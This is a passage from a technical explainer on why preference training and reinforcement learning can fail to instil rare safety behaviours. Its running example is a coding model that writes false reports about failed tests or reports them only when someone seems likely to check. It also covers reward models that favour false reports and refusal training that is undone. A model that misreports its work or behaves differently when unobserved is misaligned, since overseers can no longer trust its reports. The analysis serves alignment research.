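Suppose the reference model writes the honest report with probability 5% and the false one with probability 60%, so $\delta_{\text{ref}}=-\ln12\approx-2.48$. With $\Delta r=1$ and $\beta=1$, the RLHF optimum is $\delta^*\approx-1.48$, where the false report is still 4.4 times as likely as the honest one. DPO's loss has its minimum at the same point, because with unlimited data DPO recovers any true reward that the model class can express, which gives the formula above, $\beta(\delta-\delta_{\text{ref}})=\Delta r$.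 The two optima coincide whatever the sign of $\delta^*$, so Yang and colleagues' condition shows when the shared optimum favours the right response, not when the methods differ. The methods differ when the model class cannot express the true reward, as in the earlier examples of misspecification.

Yang and colleagues are on firmer ground in describing a region where the loss is lower than at the start while the preference is still wrong,

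$$\delta_{\text{ref}}<\delta<0.$$

In the example, the average DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 as $\delta$ rises from −2.48 to −1.48, which is all within this region. The paper also argues that the gradient becomes so weak there that training gets trapped. The relevant factor in the gradient starts at 0.5 for any $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ and equals $\sigma(\beta\delta_{\text{ref}})$ when $\delta$ reaches zero. That value is 0.08 in the example and 0.44 with $\beta=0.1$, so training may slow down but need not stop. A developer can detect the problem by checking which response in each pair the model finds more probable. The proposed fix, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a constraint that pushes $\delta$ above zero.

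### When both responses lose probability

A positive $\delta$ is not enough either, since the DPO loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. Suppose an honest report has a log-probability of −100 and a false one −101, and DPO changes these to −105 and −120. The gap widens from 1 to 15, but the honest report is now 148 times less probable.

This alone doesn't make the model less honest. Before training, these two exact texts had a combined probability of about $5\times10^{-44}$, so the model almost always wrote some other report. How honest the model is depends on the total probability of all honest reports, which the DPO loss does not measure.

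In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse. Many earlier papers had observed the effect during training, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) documents it on test data too.

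The way a model represents tokens can cause the displacement. Suppose the last layer represents each of three answers by one number, +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and each answer's logit is this number times a hidden state $h$. At $h=0$, each answer has a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises $h$, because −1 is greater than −2, but a higher $h$ also favours "Yes" over both. At $h=1$, "Never" has dropped to 4% and "No" to 11%, while "Yes" has risen to 84%.

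Razin and colleagues saw this in real models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, while versions of "Yes" became more likely. In the largest drop they report, Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. That drop was benign because the probability moved to variants of "Yes" with different spacing or capitals.

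For longer responses, they derive a score from the model's hidden states. Let $S_+$ be the sum of the hidden states across the preferred response and $S_-$ the same sum for the other. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$S_+\cdot S_--\|S_+\|^2,$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. If $S_+=(3,4)$, for example, the score is 25 for $S_-=(6,8)$, which points the same way, and −25 for the perpendicular $S_-=(4,-3)$. The derivation treats every hidden state as a free parameter, which no real network allows, but in experiments the score did identify the training pairs that contributed most to displacement.

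When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to compliant answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss. Im and Li's theory would not have predicted the failure because it is based on how far apart the prompts are, so a developer also has to check how similar the two responses in each pair are.

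### Why safe and harmful prompts move apart

A model's next-token probabilities depend only on its final hidden state. If training makes it begin a refusal after harmful prompts and an answer after safe ones, the final hidden states for the two kinds of prompt have to differ. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, give a more general account. They show that the losses of several preference-training methods, at their minimum, measure how different the distributions of good and bad responses are. For some of these methods, the ideal trained model multiplies the reference probability of each response by an increasing function of

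$$R(x,y)=\frac{p_{\text{good}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{bad}}(y\mid x)}$$

and rescales. A refusal has a high $R$ after a harmful prompt. If the training pairs for safe prompts contrast an answer with a refusal, a refusal has a low $R$ there. Ordinary preference data for safe prompts contrast a better answer with a worse one, so they give the model less reason to separate the two kinds of prompt.

Haldar and colleagues prove that a classifier built from the ideal model's response probabilities labels every prompt correctly as safe or harmful, and with more confidence after training on pairs of answers and refusals. But the classifier averages only over responses that suit the prompt's true label, so it can't be computed without already knowing that label. The theorem also applies to response probabilities, not hidden states, and it doesn't cover DPO, because Haldar and colleagues could not prove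 the formula for DPO's ideal model. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, where responses with above-average reward count as good. Its theorems assume unlimited samples for each prompt and exact optimisation in every round.

To measure separation in real models, Haldar and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance, which is larger when two clusters overlap less. For two normal distributions with means $d$ apart and the same standard deviation $s$, it is $d^2/(8s^2)$, which is 2 when $d=4s$ and 0.125 when $d=s$. They trained five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with four methods each. The base models already separated safe and harmful prompts to some extent, with distances between 1.1 and 2.1. After training, the distances were between 1.2 and 11.8. DPO usually gave less separation than the other methods,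 and on Mistral-7B it left the distance slightly below the base model's.

They then measured how often adversarial prompts from a public benchmark produced a harmful response. Across models, they report a correlation of −0.44 between the distance and this rate ($p=0.027$), so distance accounts for about 19% of the variance. Their plot uses the logarithm of the rate. On the raw rates listed for the 20 trained models, the correlation is about −0.30 and not statistically significant. The silhouette score, which measures how tightly each prompt fits its own cluster, had no significant correlation with the rate. A model with a larger distance can also have a much higher rate. Mistral-7B after DPO had a distance of 2.0 and responded harmfully to 88% of the prompts, while Gemma-2-2B after DPO had a distance of 1.2 and responded harmfully to 5%.

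Comparing training datasets gives better evidence of a causal link. Haldar and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on two datasets, one of ordinary preferences and one that paired an answer with a refusal for each prompt. The second dataset increased the distance by 15% with DPO and by more than 125% with two other methods, and it reduced the failure rate by 30% to 59%, depending on the method. But the two datasets also teach different responses, so the change in separation may not be what made the models more robust.

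### A rare behaviour that context can bring back

Separation can also be a weakness. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, introduce a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, in which each sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,$$

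where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well and $\alpha>0$ is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. The theorem assumes that the average score of $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible context. It also assumes that each further sentence written by $P_-$ is, on average, more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ by at least $b$ on a log scale. Then for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a context of

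$$\frac1b\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log4\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma+\varepsilon$.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. Each sentence that is more typical of $P_-$ multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by about $e^b$. If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $b=5$, three such sentences raise those odds to about 3 to 1. If the model writes $n$ responses and only the best is kept, the length in the theorem grows by only $(\log n)/b$ sentences, or about 1.4 sentences for a thousand responses with the same $b$.

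Training that makes bad behaviour rarer can also make it more distinct. Suppose training reduces the bad component's weight $\alpha$ from 1% to one in a trillion but raises $b$ from 4 to 20. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the length in the theorem still falls from 2.7 sentences to 1.7. Wolf and colleagues estimated that $b$ was about five times as large in a chat model trained with RLHF as in the corresponding pretrained model. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins and offer the estimate only as a hint.

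Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires more than a finite probability of bad behaviour, although they summarise it as applying to any behaviour that has one. If a model writes each sentence independently, with a 1% chance of a bad one, bad behaviour has a positive probability, but no context can raise the chance of a bad sentence above 1%. This model is not a mixture of the required kind, because a run of $n$ bad sentences has probability $0.01^n$, which eventually falls below $\alpha$ times its probability under any persistently bad component. As Wolf and colleagues point out, any distribution over text can be split into two parts, for instance by the source of the training data. But the theorem requires the bad part to stay bad in every context and to stay distinct from the good part. A model that reliably returns to good behaviour after bad text would not meet this requirement.

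Real language models adapt to what they have read, so the mixture is more plausible for them than for the model with independent sentences. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 13B chat, the average score fell as the context grew, and the drop came at about three sentences, as their estimates predicted. They tested two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, on models from 2023.

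If the assumptions do hold, no guarantee can cover every input unless $\alpha$ is zero or contexts are short. To keep the bad component's weight below one half through 100 sentences at $b=5$, a developer would need an $\alpha$ below about $10^{-217}$, which no amount of sampling could confirm. A guarantee on average over ordinary sessions could still hold if such contexts are rare.

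## Why reinforcement learning needs the behaviour to appear in samples

Policy gradient methods can reinforce a behaviour only after the model has produced it. Suppose that after a session with a failed test the coding model writes one of just two reports. The honest one has probability $p$ and earns a reward of 1, and the false one earns 0. If a single parameter sets $p=\sigma(\theta)$, the expected reward is $p$ and its gradient is

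$$\frac{dp}{d\theta}=p(1-p).$$

When $p$ is $10^{-6}$, the gradient is also about $10^{-6}$. With infinitely small steps, $p$ grows at the rate $p^2(1-p)^2$ and takes about a million units of time to reach one half. The first doubling, from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, takes half of that time.

This calculation uses the exact average over all responses. A batch of 10,000 sampled reports has only about a 1% chance of including an honest one, and without one the estimated gradient is zero.

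SFT doesn't have this problem, because a demonstration supplies the honest report. The loss is $-\log p$, and the update to $\theta$ is proportional to $1-p$, which is almost 1 when honest reports are rare. Starting from one in a million, $p$ reaches one half in about 15 units of time. This is why developers usually run SFT first. Even a short SFT phase helps a lot. About 9 units raise $p$ to 1%, and the policy gradient then needs about 108 more units to reach one half.

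The factor $p(1-p)$ is also tiny when $p$ is close to 1. If the coding model writes a false report in one session in a million, reinforcement learning hardly ever samples one and so has almost nothing to correct. SFT has the same problem, since $1-p$ is also tiny.

### When the sampled responses earn similar rewards

The gradient for a prompt vanishes whenever the model's responses to it earn nearly the same reward, even if a much better response exists. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, identified this general form of the problem. For responses of $L$ tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that

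$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,G(x)\,s(x)^{2/3},$$

where $V(x)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses, and $G(x)$ measures how strongly the logits react to a small change in the parameters. In the example with two reports, $L=G=1$ and $s=0.001$, so the bound is 0.06. The true gradient is about 60,000 times smaller.

They also compare training times for a linear model whose inputs are perpendicular to each other. A policy gradient needs time at least proportional to $1/s^2$, whereas SFT needs time at most proportional to $\log(1/s)$. These bounds agree with the million and 15 units in the example.

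Adam doesn't solve the problem. It rescales the update for a whole batch of prompts, and prompts with varied rewards still dominate that update.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three had many prompts on which the base model's rewards were low and hardly varied. In one of these, where the model answers questions about a passage, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when SFT came first. Higher learning rates and more random sampling did not help. When SFT was cut to 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled inputs, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT.

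Poor sampling could also have caused these failures. To separate the two explanations, Razin and colleagues trained classifiers with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient. Training with the exact policy gradient still made little progress on inputs where the reward hardly varied across the initial model's outputs, while SFT quickly learned the right labels. All these models are tiny by current standards, but the theorem applies to any network that uses a softmax to turn logits into probabilities.

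### The coverage coefficient and a lower bound

A cleverer learning algorithm could try to look for the rare response deliberately. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask how much this can help. They take the goal to be the model $\pi^*_\beta$ with the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They define the coverage coefficient as

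$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The coefficient $C$ is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a high reward turns up by chance, so a large coefficient means poor coverage. In the example with two reports, $\pi^*_\beta$ multiplies the odds of the honest report by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.05$, it writes the honest report 99.8% of the time, and $C$ is about 998,000. With the stronger penalty $\beta=0.1$, $C$ is only about 21,600, but $\pi^*_\beta$ writes the honest report only 2% of the time. A small coefficient is therefore encouraging only if $\pi^*_\beta$ itself has the behaviour.

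The models in the theorem adjust the base model's probabilities using $d$ fixed features of each response. In each call, the learner chooses a prompt and any parameters $\theta$, and receives a response sampled from the model with those parameters, along with the response's features. It can also query the reward of a response, and it can base each choice on the results of earlier calls and queries. But it has no access to the features of responses it hasn't sampled.

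Suppose that rewards differ by at most 1, that there are $Y$ possible responses, and that the learner must succeed on every problem with a coverage coefficient of at most $C^*$. It then needs either at least $Y/8$ reward queries or a number of sampling calls of order

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C^*\right\}.$$

The learner cannot feasibly ask about every response in turn, because there are roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. With $\beta=0.025$, $d=64{,}000$ and $C^*=10^6$, the first two terms are each about 485 million, and the learner needs on the order of a million calls.

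The proof uses a single prompt with one good response, which the base model rarely writes. Other models in the class rarely write it either, unless $\theta$ points almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can search through the possible directions, whose number grows exponentially with $d$, or it can draw about $C$ responses from the base model to find the good one. The other responses don't help it find the good one faster. In practice, honest reports may be easier to find, since partly honest reports might earn partial rewards.

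The bound applies to computation, and the number of ratings can be much smaller. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many pairs of responses from the base model but collects rewards only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier rated pairs don't cover. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to $C$, but the number of ratings depends on $C$ only through logarithmic factors. Each response from the resulting model can also take about $C$ draws from the base model. For a company that pays people to rate reports, a rare behaviour therefore mainly increases what it spends on computing.

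### Response length and rewards for intermediate steps

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, show how the length of a response can make the problem exponentially worse. They train a linear layer on fixed features. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, with $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, and some setting of the weights scores each correct next token above all others by a margin $\gamma$. The reward is 1 for the complete correct response and 0 for anything else. On prompts where the base model gives the correct response probability $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient raises this to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

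$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac1\alpha+\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

reward queries, up to logarithmic factors. A base model that guesses each token at random has $\alpha=k^{-N}$.

The bound on the error over all prompts depends on the likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$, which is roughly the probability of the correct response that the base model meets or exceeds on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Suppose a base model gives the correct response a probability of 10% on 97% of prompts, but only $k^{-N}$, the same as random guessing, on the other 3%. Then $Q(5\%)$ is 0.1, and reducing the error to 5% takes relatively few queries. But $Q(1\%)$ is $k^{-N}$, so reducing it to 1% may take a number of queries that grows exponentially with $N$.

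Their lower bound shows that, for some base models and features, every algorithm that sees only the final reward needs about $1/(\gamma^2Q(\varepsilon))$ queries. Better pretraining doesn't remove this base model barrier. In the worst case, a base model trained on too few examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ has a $Q(\varepsilon)$ no higher than $k^{-N}$. With substantially more examples, supervised training alone reaches that error, so reinforcement learning adds little.

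Rewards for intermediate steps avoid this barrier. If the learner can check after each token whether the response is correct so far, it can find the right token at one position before moving to the next, which reduces the worst-case factor from $k^N$ to $Nk$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu simulated a task with $N=128$ and $k=32$, for which $k^N$ is about $5\times10^{192}$ and $Nk$ is 4,096. The inputs formed 32 clusters. At the centres of four clusters, the base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$. After 4,000 steps of policy gradient with final rewards, all four probabilities were still near zero, even though the model improved on other inputs and used the same weights for all of them. With rewards for each step, the average probability over the four centres rose.

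Honest reports differ from this setup because they can be phrased in many ways. The chance of sampling one depends on how many choices have to be right, and most words in a long report don't affect its honesty. If a report requires 20 independent choices and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, it gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. Someone who can check each choice separately needs about two attempts per choice, or 40 in total. The theorem for step rewards assumes that every such check is accurate.

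They also sampled 64 answers to each of 500 maths problems from Qwen3-8B, before and after the developer's own further training. On the hardest problems, neither version produced a correct answer. They take this as a sign that training did not extend what the base model could do. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so this test can't distinguish a small chance of success from none.

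### How training can lose good coverage

A base model with good coverage can lose it during reinforcement learning. Let the coding model have a separate logit $\theta_i$ for each possible report. The policy gradient moves each logit at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the report's probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. A common report with a nearly perfect reward can therefore gain faster than a rarer report with a perfect one.

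Suppose a complete report names every failed test, earns a reward of 1 and has an initial probability of one sixth. A vague report mentions only that some tests may need attention, earns 0.9 and has an initial probability of one third. The remaining half of the probability is spread over a huge number of false reports that earn 0, each too rare for its own logit to move much. Under the exact policy gradient, the complete report's probability rises slightly, then falls to 0.4% before it starts to recover, while the average reward rises throughout. If the vague report earns 0.95 instead, the complete report's probability falls to about 6 in a billion.

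Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this coverage collapse can be exponentially bad. They measure coverage by the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability that the model writes an optimal response. For any small $\varepsilon$, they construct a problem with a single prompt where this number is at most 6 for the base model, so sampling from the base model would find an optimal response in at most six attempts on average. During training the number grows to $e^{c/\sqrt\varepsilon}$ for some constant $c$, and the number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward is at least proportional to that. The proof uses exact gradients, so better sampling during training wouldn't help.

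A KL penalty that keeps the model close to the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty's weight has to be of order $\varepsilon$ for the model to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. A penalty that weak counteracts the collapse only after coverage has become exponentially bad.

Huang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty and keep changing the model it refers to. In each round, training stays close to the latest model $\pi_t$ and aims for

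$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)},$$

and the result becomes the reference for the next round. If every round hits its target exactly, the model after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{t\eta r}$, and optimal responses never become less likely. The table applies this to the example with $\eta=1$.

| Stage | Complete report | Vague report | False reports | Average reward |
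|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17% | 33% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Policy gradient, lowest point | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 10 rounds with resets | 58% | 42% | under 0.1% | 0.96 |
| 53 rounds with resets | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | 0.999 |

Real training only approximates each target. Huang and colleagues prove that if the errors are small enough, the average reward after $T$ rounds is within $\log(2C_{\text{base}})/(\eta T)$ of the best possible, where $C_{\text{base}}$ is their measure for the base model. They also prove that simplified versions of several widely used algorithms keep the errors small enough, provided that training adjusts only a linear layer on fixed features and the reward is linear in those features. These include a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method, and an algorithm resembling the method behind the Kimi language models.

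The protection for individual prompts is weaker. The theorem guarantees that optimal responses stay at least half as likely as in the base model, but only for a share $1-1/(2\sqrt{\log(eT)})$ of prompts. That share is 78% for $T=53$ rounds and 82% for 1,000. Reaching 99% would take about $10^{1085}$ rounds. The bound on the average reward still holds, but the theorem doesn't identify which prompts fall outside the guarantee, and they could be the ones that matter most for safety.

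### Experiments with high, low and no initial probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly changed the initial probability of a behaviour, which was writing a particular film quotation. The reward was 1 for the exact words and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for length. They used three versions of each of four models: one unchanged, one given SFT to make the quotation more likely, and one trained to make it less likely. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

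| Model | Made more likely | Unchanged | Made less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Every model that started above 3% learned the quotation, and none that started at 0.00% did. A model that scores 0.00% in 10,000 samples could still have a true rate of up to about 0.03%. Clay and colleagues' own figures show a twentyfold increase for the unchanged Qwen3-1.7B, although they write that it failed entirely.

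The results for the unchanged models look more like slow learning than a sharp threshold. In the example with two reports, going from 0.48% to 10% takes about 205 units of time, and going from 0.31% to 0.71% takes about 183. Within either time, a behaviour that starts at 3.52% gets above 99%, as it did in Qwen2-7B. Three models are too few to confirm the formula, and it doesn't fit the Qwen2-1.5B version that started at 7.96%, which reached only 92.5% when the formula predicts more than 99%.

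No single starting probability is high enough in every case. Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one competition maths problem, which it initially solved in 5 of 128 samples (3.9%). After training with a reward only for the right final answer, it solved the problem in 13 of 128 (10.2%), an increase that could partly be chance. A similar starting rate had been enough for Qwen2-7B to learn the quotation almost perfectly.

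They then added partial credit, with a language model judging whether each answer contained any of five key steps, and the success rate rose to 92.2%. For the quotation, rewarding text for how closely it matched the exact words raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50%. Clay and colleagues conclude that sufficiently detailed rewards can teach behaviours that are vanishingly rare at first, but their successes started from 3.9% and 0.48%, which is far from vanishingly rare. The version of the maths model that started at 0% learned some of the steps when rewarded for them, but never gave the right answer.

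All of these results assume that the model's sampling is not strategically altered, an assumption that Buhl and colleagues' debate safety case leaves unresolved.

If the base model almost never shows a safety behaviour, a developer can write demonstrations of it or reward partial progress towards it. Writing demonstrations requires someone who can produce the right response, and rewarding partial progress requires someone who knows which steps lead to it. In the maths experiment, the researchers chose the five steps from a complete solution they already had. A developer who can recognise good behaviour only in the finished response can do neither, and must rely on the base model to produce it by chance.

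## When good results in training carry over to other situations

Suppose the coding model reported every failed test during training. Several rules could have produced this record. The model might report any failure that appears in the log. It might report a failure only if the last line of the log contains the word "FAILED", because the test program used in training prints its result there. Or it might report failures only in sessions that somebody seems likely to check. These rules lead to different reports when a customer uses another test program or when nobody seems likely to check the session. Researchers call this problem underspecification, because the training data and the loss do not determine which function the network learns.

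Right answers on the training data do not determine a model's answers on other kinds of session. If each session is described by 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 kinds of session. If the training data give the right answer for 10,000 of them, $2^{1{,}038{,}576}$ functions fit those answers perfectly. For any other kind of session, exactly half of these functions answer yes and half answer no. So any reason to expect the right answer on a new kind of session has to come from the learner, for example from the implicit bias of its optimiser.

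### How the random seed can decide

Take a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ if a test failed and $-1$ otherwise, and let $x_2$ be $+1$ if the last line contains "FAILED" and $-1$ otherwise. In training the two always agree, so the only inputs are $(1,1)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,-1)$ with label $-1$. Every gradient is a multiple of $(1,1)$, so gradient descent on the squared loss changes both weights equally until $w_1+w_2=1$, and the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its random starting value.

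If the model is then given a log in which a test failed but the last line doesn't show it, the input is $(1,-1)$ and the output is $w_1-w_2$, which training never changed. If the starting weights are independent draws from the same distribution, half of all random seeds produce a model that detects the failure and half produce one that misses it, though all these models have zero training loss.

Language models can show the same pattern. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. On new sentences similar to the training data, accuracy was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. BERT is much smaller than today's large models,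 which may vary less.

### What a test on fresh data guarantees

If 3,000 fresh sessions from the training distribution contain no false reports, a developer can be 95% confident that the model's rate of false reports on that distribution is at most about 0.1%. If real use differs from the training distribution, this bound must be multiplied by the largest factor by which any kind of session becomes more common. For example, if sessions with a new test program make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 10% of real use, the factor is 100 and the bound rises from 0.1% to 10%. If such sessions never occur in training, there is no bound. Guaranteeing a low rate in real use therefore requires an assumption about how the two distributions can differ.

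### Low reward error with high regret

Reinforcement learning creates a distribution shift of its own. In RLHF, the reward model learns from responses that an earlier model wrote, and optimisation then changes which responses the model writes. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low error in the reward model guarantees a good policy, meaning a good rule for choosing responses. They measure how bad a policy $\hat\pi$ is by its regret,

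$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)},$$

where $J$ is the expected true reward. The best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. An error-regret mismatch occurs when the reward model has a low average error on its training distribution, but the policy that maximises the learned reward has high regret.

Suppose the coding model can write three reports after a session with a failed test.

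| Report | Frequency in the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False, in an unusual format | 0.1% | 0 | 10 |

The error of 10 on the false report adds only $0.001\times10=0.01$ to the average error. The reward model also misranks only 0.2% of random pairs. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always writes the false report, so its regret is 1.

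Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution safe, for an error limit $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a regret below $L$. They measure error relative to the range of the true reward. Any distribution that gives every action a positive probability is safe for a small enough $\varepsilon$. In the example, a reward model can rank the false report first if it raises that report's reward by 1 relative to the honest report's. This adds at least 0.001 to the average error, so the error has to stay below 0.001.

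For tasks with many steps, they prove that a distribution $D$ is safe if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range}J}{\operatorname{range}R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $\gamma<1$ discounts later rewards. The minimum is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action, and the bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. With $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$. No reward model will ever be that accurate.

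For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a distribution is unsafe if the actions of some bad policy (one with regret of at least $L$) have a total frequency below $\varepsilon$ in the data. If there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies with no actions in common, no distribution is safe. For example, if a false report can come in 100 different formats, at least one format makes up no more than 1% of the data. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space.

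A developer could fix the problem in the example by raising the format's share of the data to 2%, but only if they anticipated the format. At 2%, an average error of 0.01 would no longer be enough to put the false report first.

The definition of safety is deliberately pessimistic, because a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe even if training would never produce that model. Fluri and colleagues therefore describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They leave open how far such errors explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

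### Why a KL penalty does not remove the problem

Under RLHF's usual KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{\hat R/\beta}$, where $\hat R$ is the learned reward. The table applies this to the example, using the frequencies in the data as the reference probabilities.

| Policy | Honest | Vague | False | Average true reward |
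|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| $\beta=1$ | 6.7% | 2.7% | 90.6% | 0.08 |
| $\beta=2$ | 60% | 31% | 9% | 0.75 |
| $\beta=5$ | 62% | 37% | 0.6% | 0.81 |

A penalty strong enough to suppress the false report also prevents nearly all of the improvement. No fixed penalty protects against rarer responses either. A response with reference probability $p$ needs a learned reward only of order $\beta\log(1/p)$ to dominate. This adds about $p\,\beta\log(1/p)$ to the average error, which shrinks to zero as $p$ does. With $\beta=1$, a false report that occurs once in a million samples needs a learned reward of about 17 to reach a 90% share, and this adds only 0.000017 to the error.

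Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for RLHF with reward models fitted to comparisons. Their result applies if every prompt has some response with a low true reward and a low enough reference probability, which seems very likely for language models. Their positive theorem for regularised training guarantees only that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy when the error is small enough.

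### Reward errors that do no harm, or help

In these calculations, the optimiser finds the policy with the highest score. A real policy gradient run starts from the base model and stops after a limited time, so a rare response may not have time to become the most common. In the example without a penalty, suppose each report has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient. The false report's probability first falls to about 0.05% and stays below 0.1% for roughly 200 units of time. By then the model writes the honest report about 99% of the time. If training continues to 300 units, the false report becomes the most common one.

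Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that reward errors on improbable outputs make little difference during a limited training time $T$. Training on the wrong reward gives nearly the same model as training on the true one, up to a total variation distance of $\epsilon$, if the initial probability of the affected outputs is at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}.$$

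Here $\Delta$ is the largest reward error and $B$ is the largest length of an output's feature vector. Because of the exponential, the guarantee lasts only a very short time. With $B=1$, $\Delta=2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, it covers an output with an initial probability of 0.001 for only 0.23 units of time. It lasts one full unit only if the initial probability is below one in two million.

An error is also usually harmless if the wrong reward is still below the model's initial average reward. In the example, the average is 0.8, so the false report would still tend to lose probability if the reward model gave it 0.4 instead of 0. The exception is a false report that shares features with highly rewarded reports, because training then raises the probability of both.

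Some errors in the reward model even speed up training. In the earlier example of coverage collapse, the vague report drew probability away from the complete one, and the complete report's probability took more than a thousand units of time to recover to one half. If the reward model wrongly gave the vague report a reward of 0, the complete report would reach one half in about 7 units. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best output is rare enough at the start.

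Partial credit does not always work. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, giving half the reward for each. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one. In that situation, rewarding the model only when it satisfied both could teach it both. When the model initially satisfied the two about equally often, either kind of reward tended to work. Partial credit helped a lot in Clay and colleagues' maths experiment, so its effect depends on the task and the starting model.

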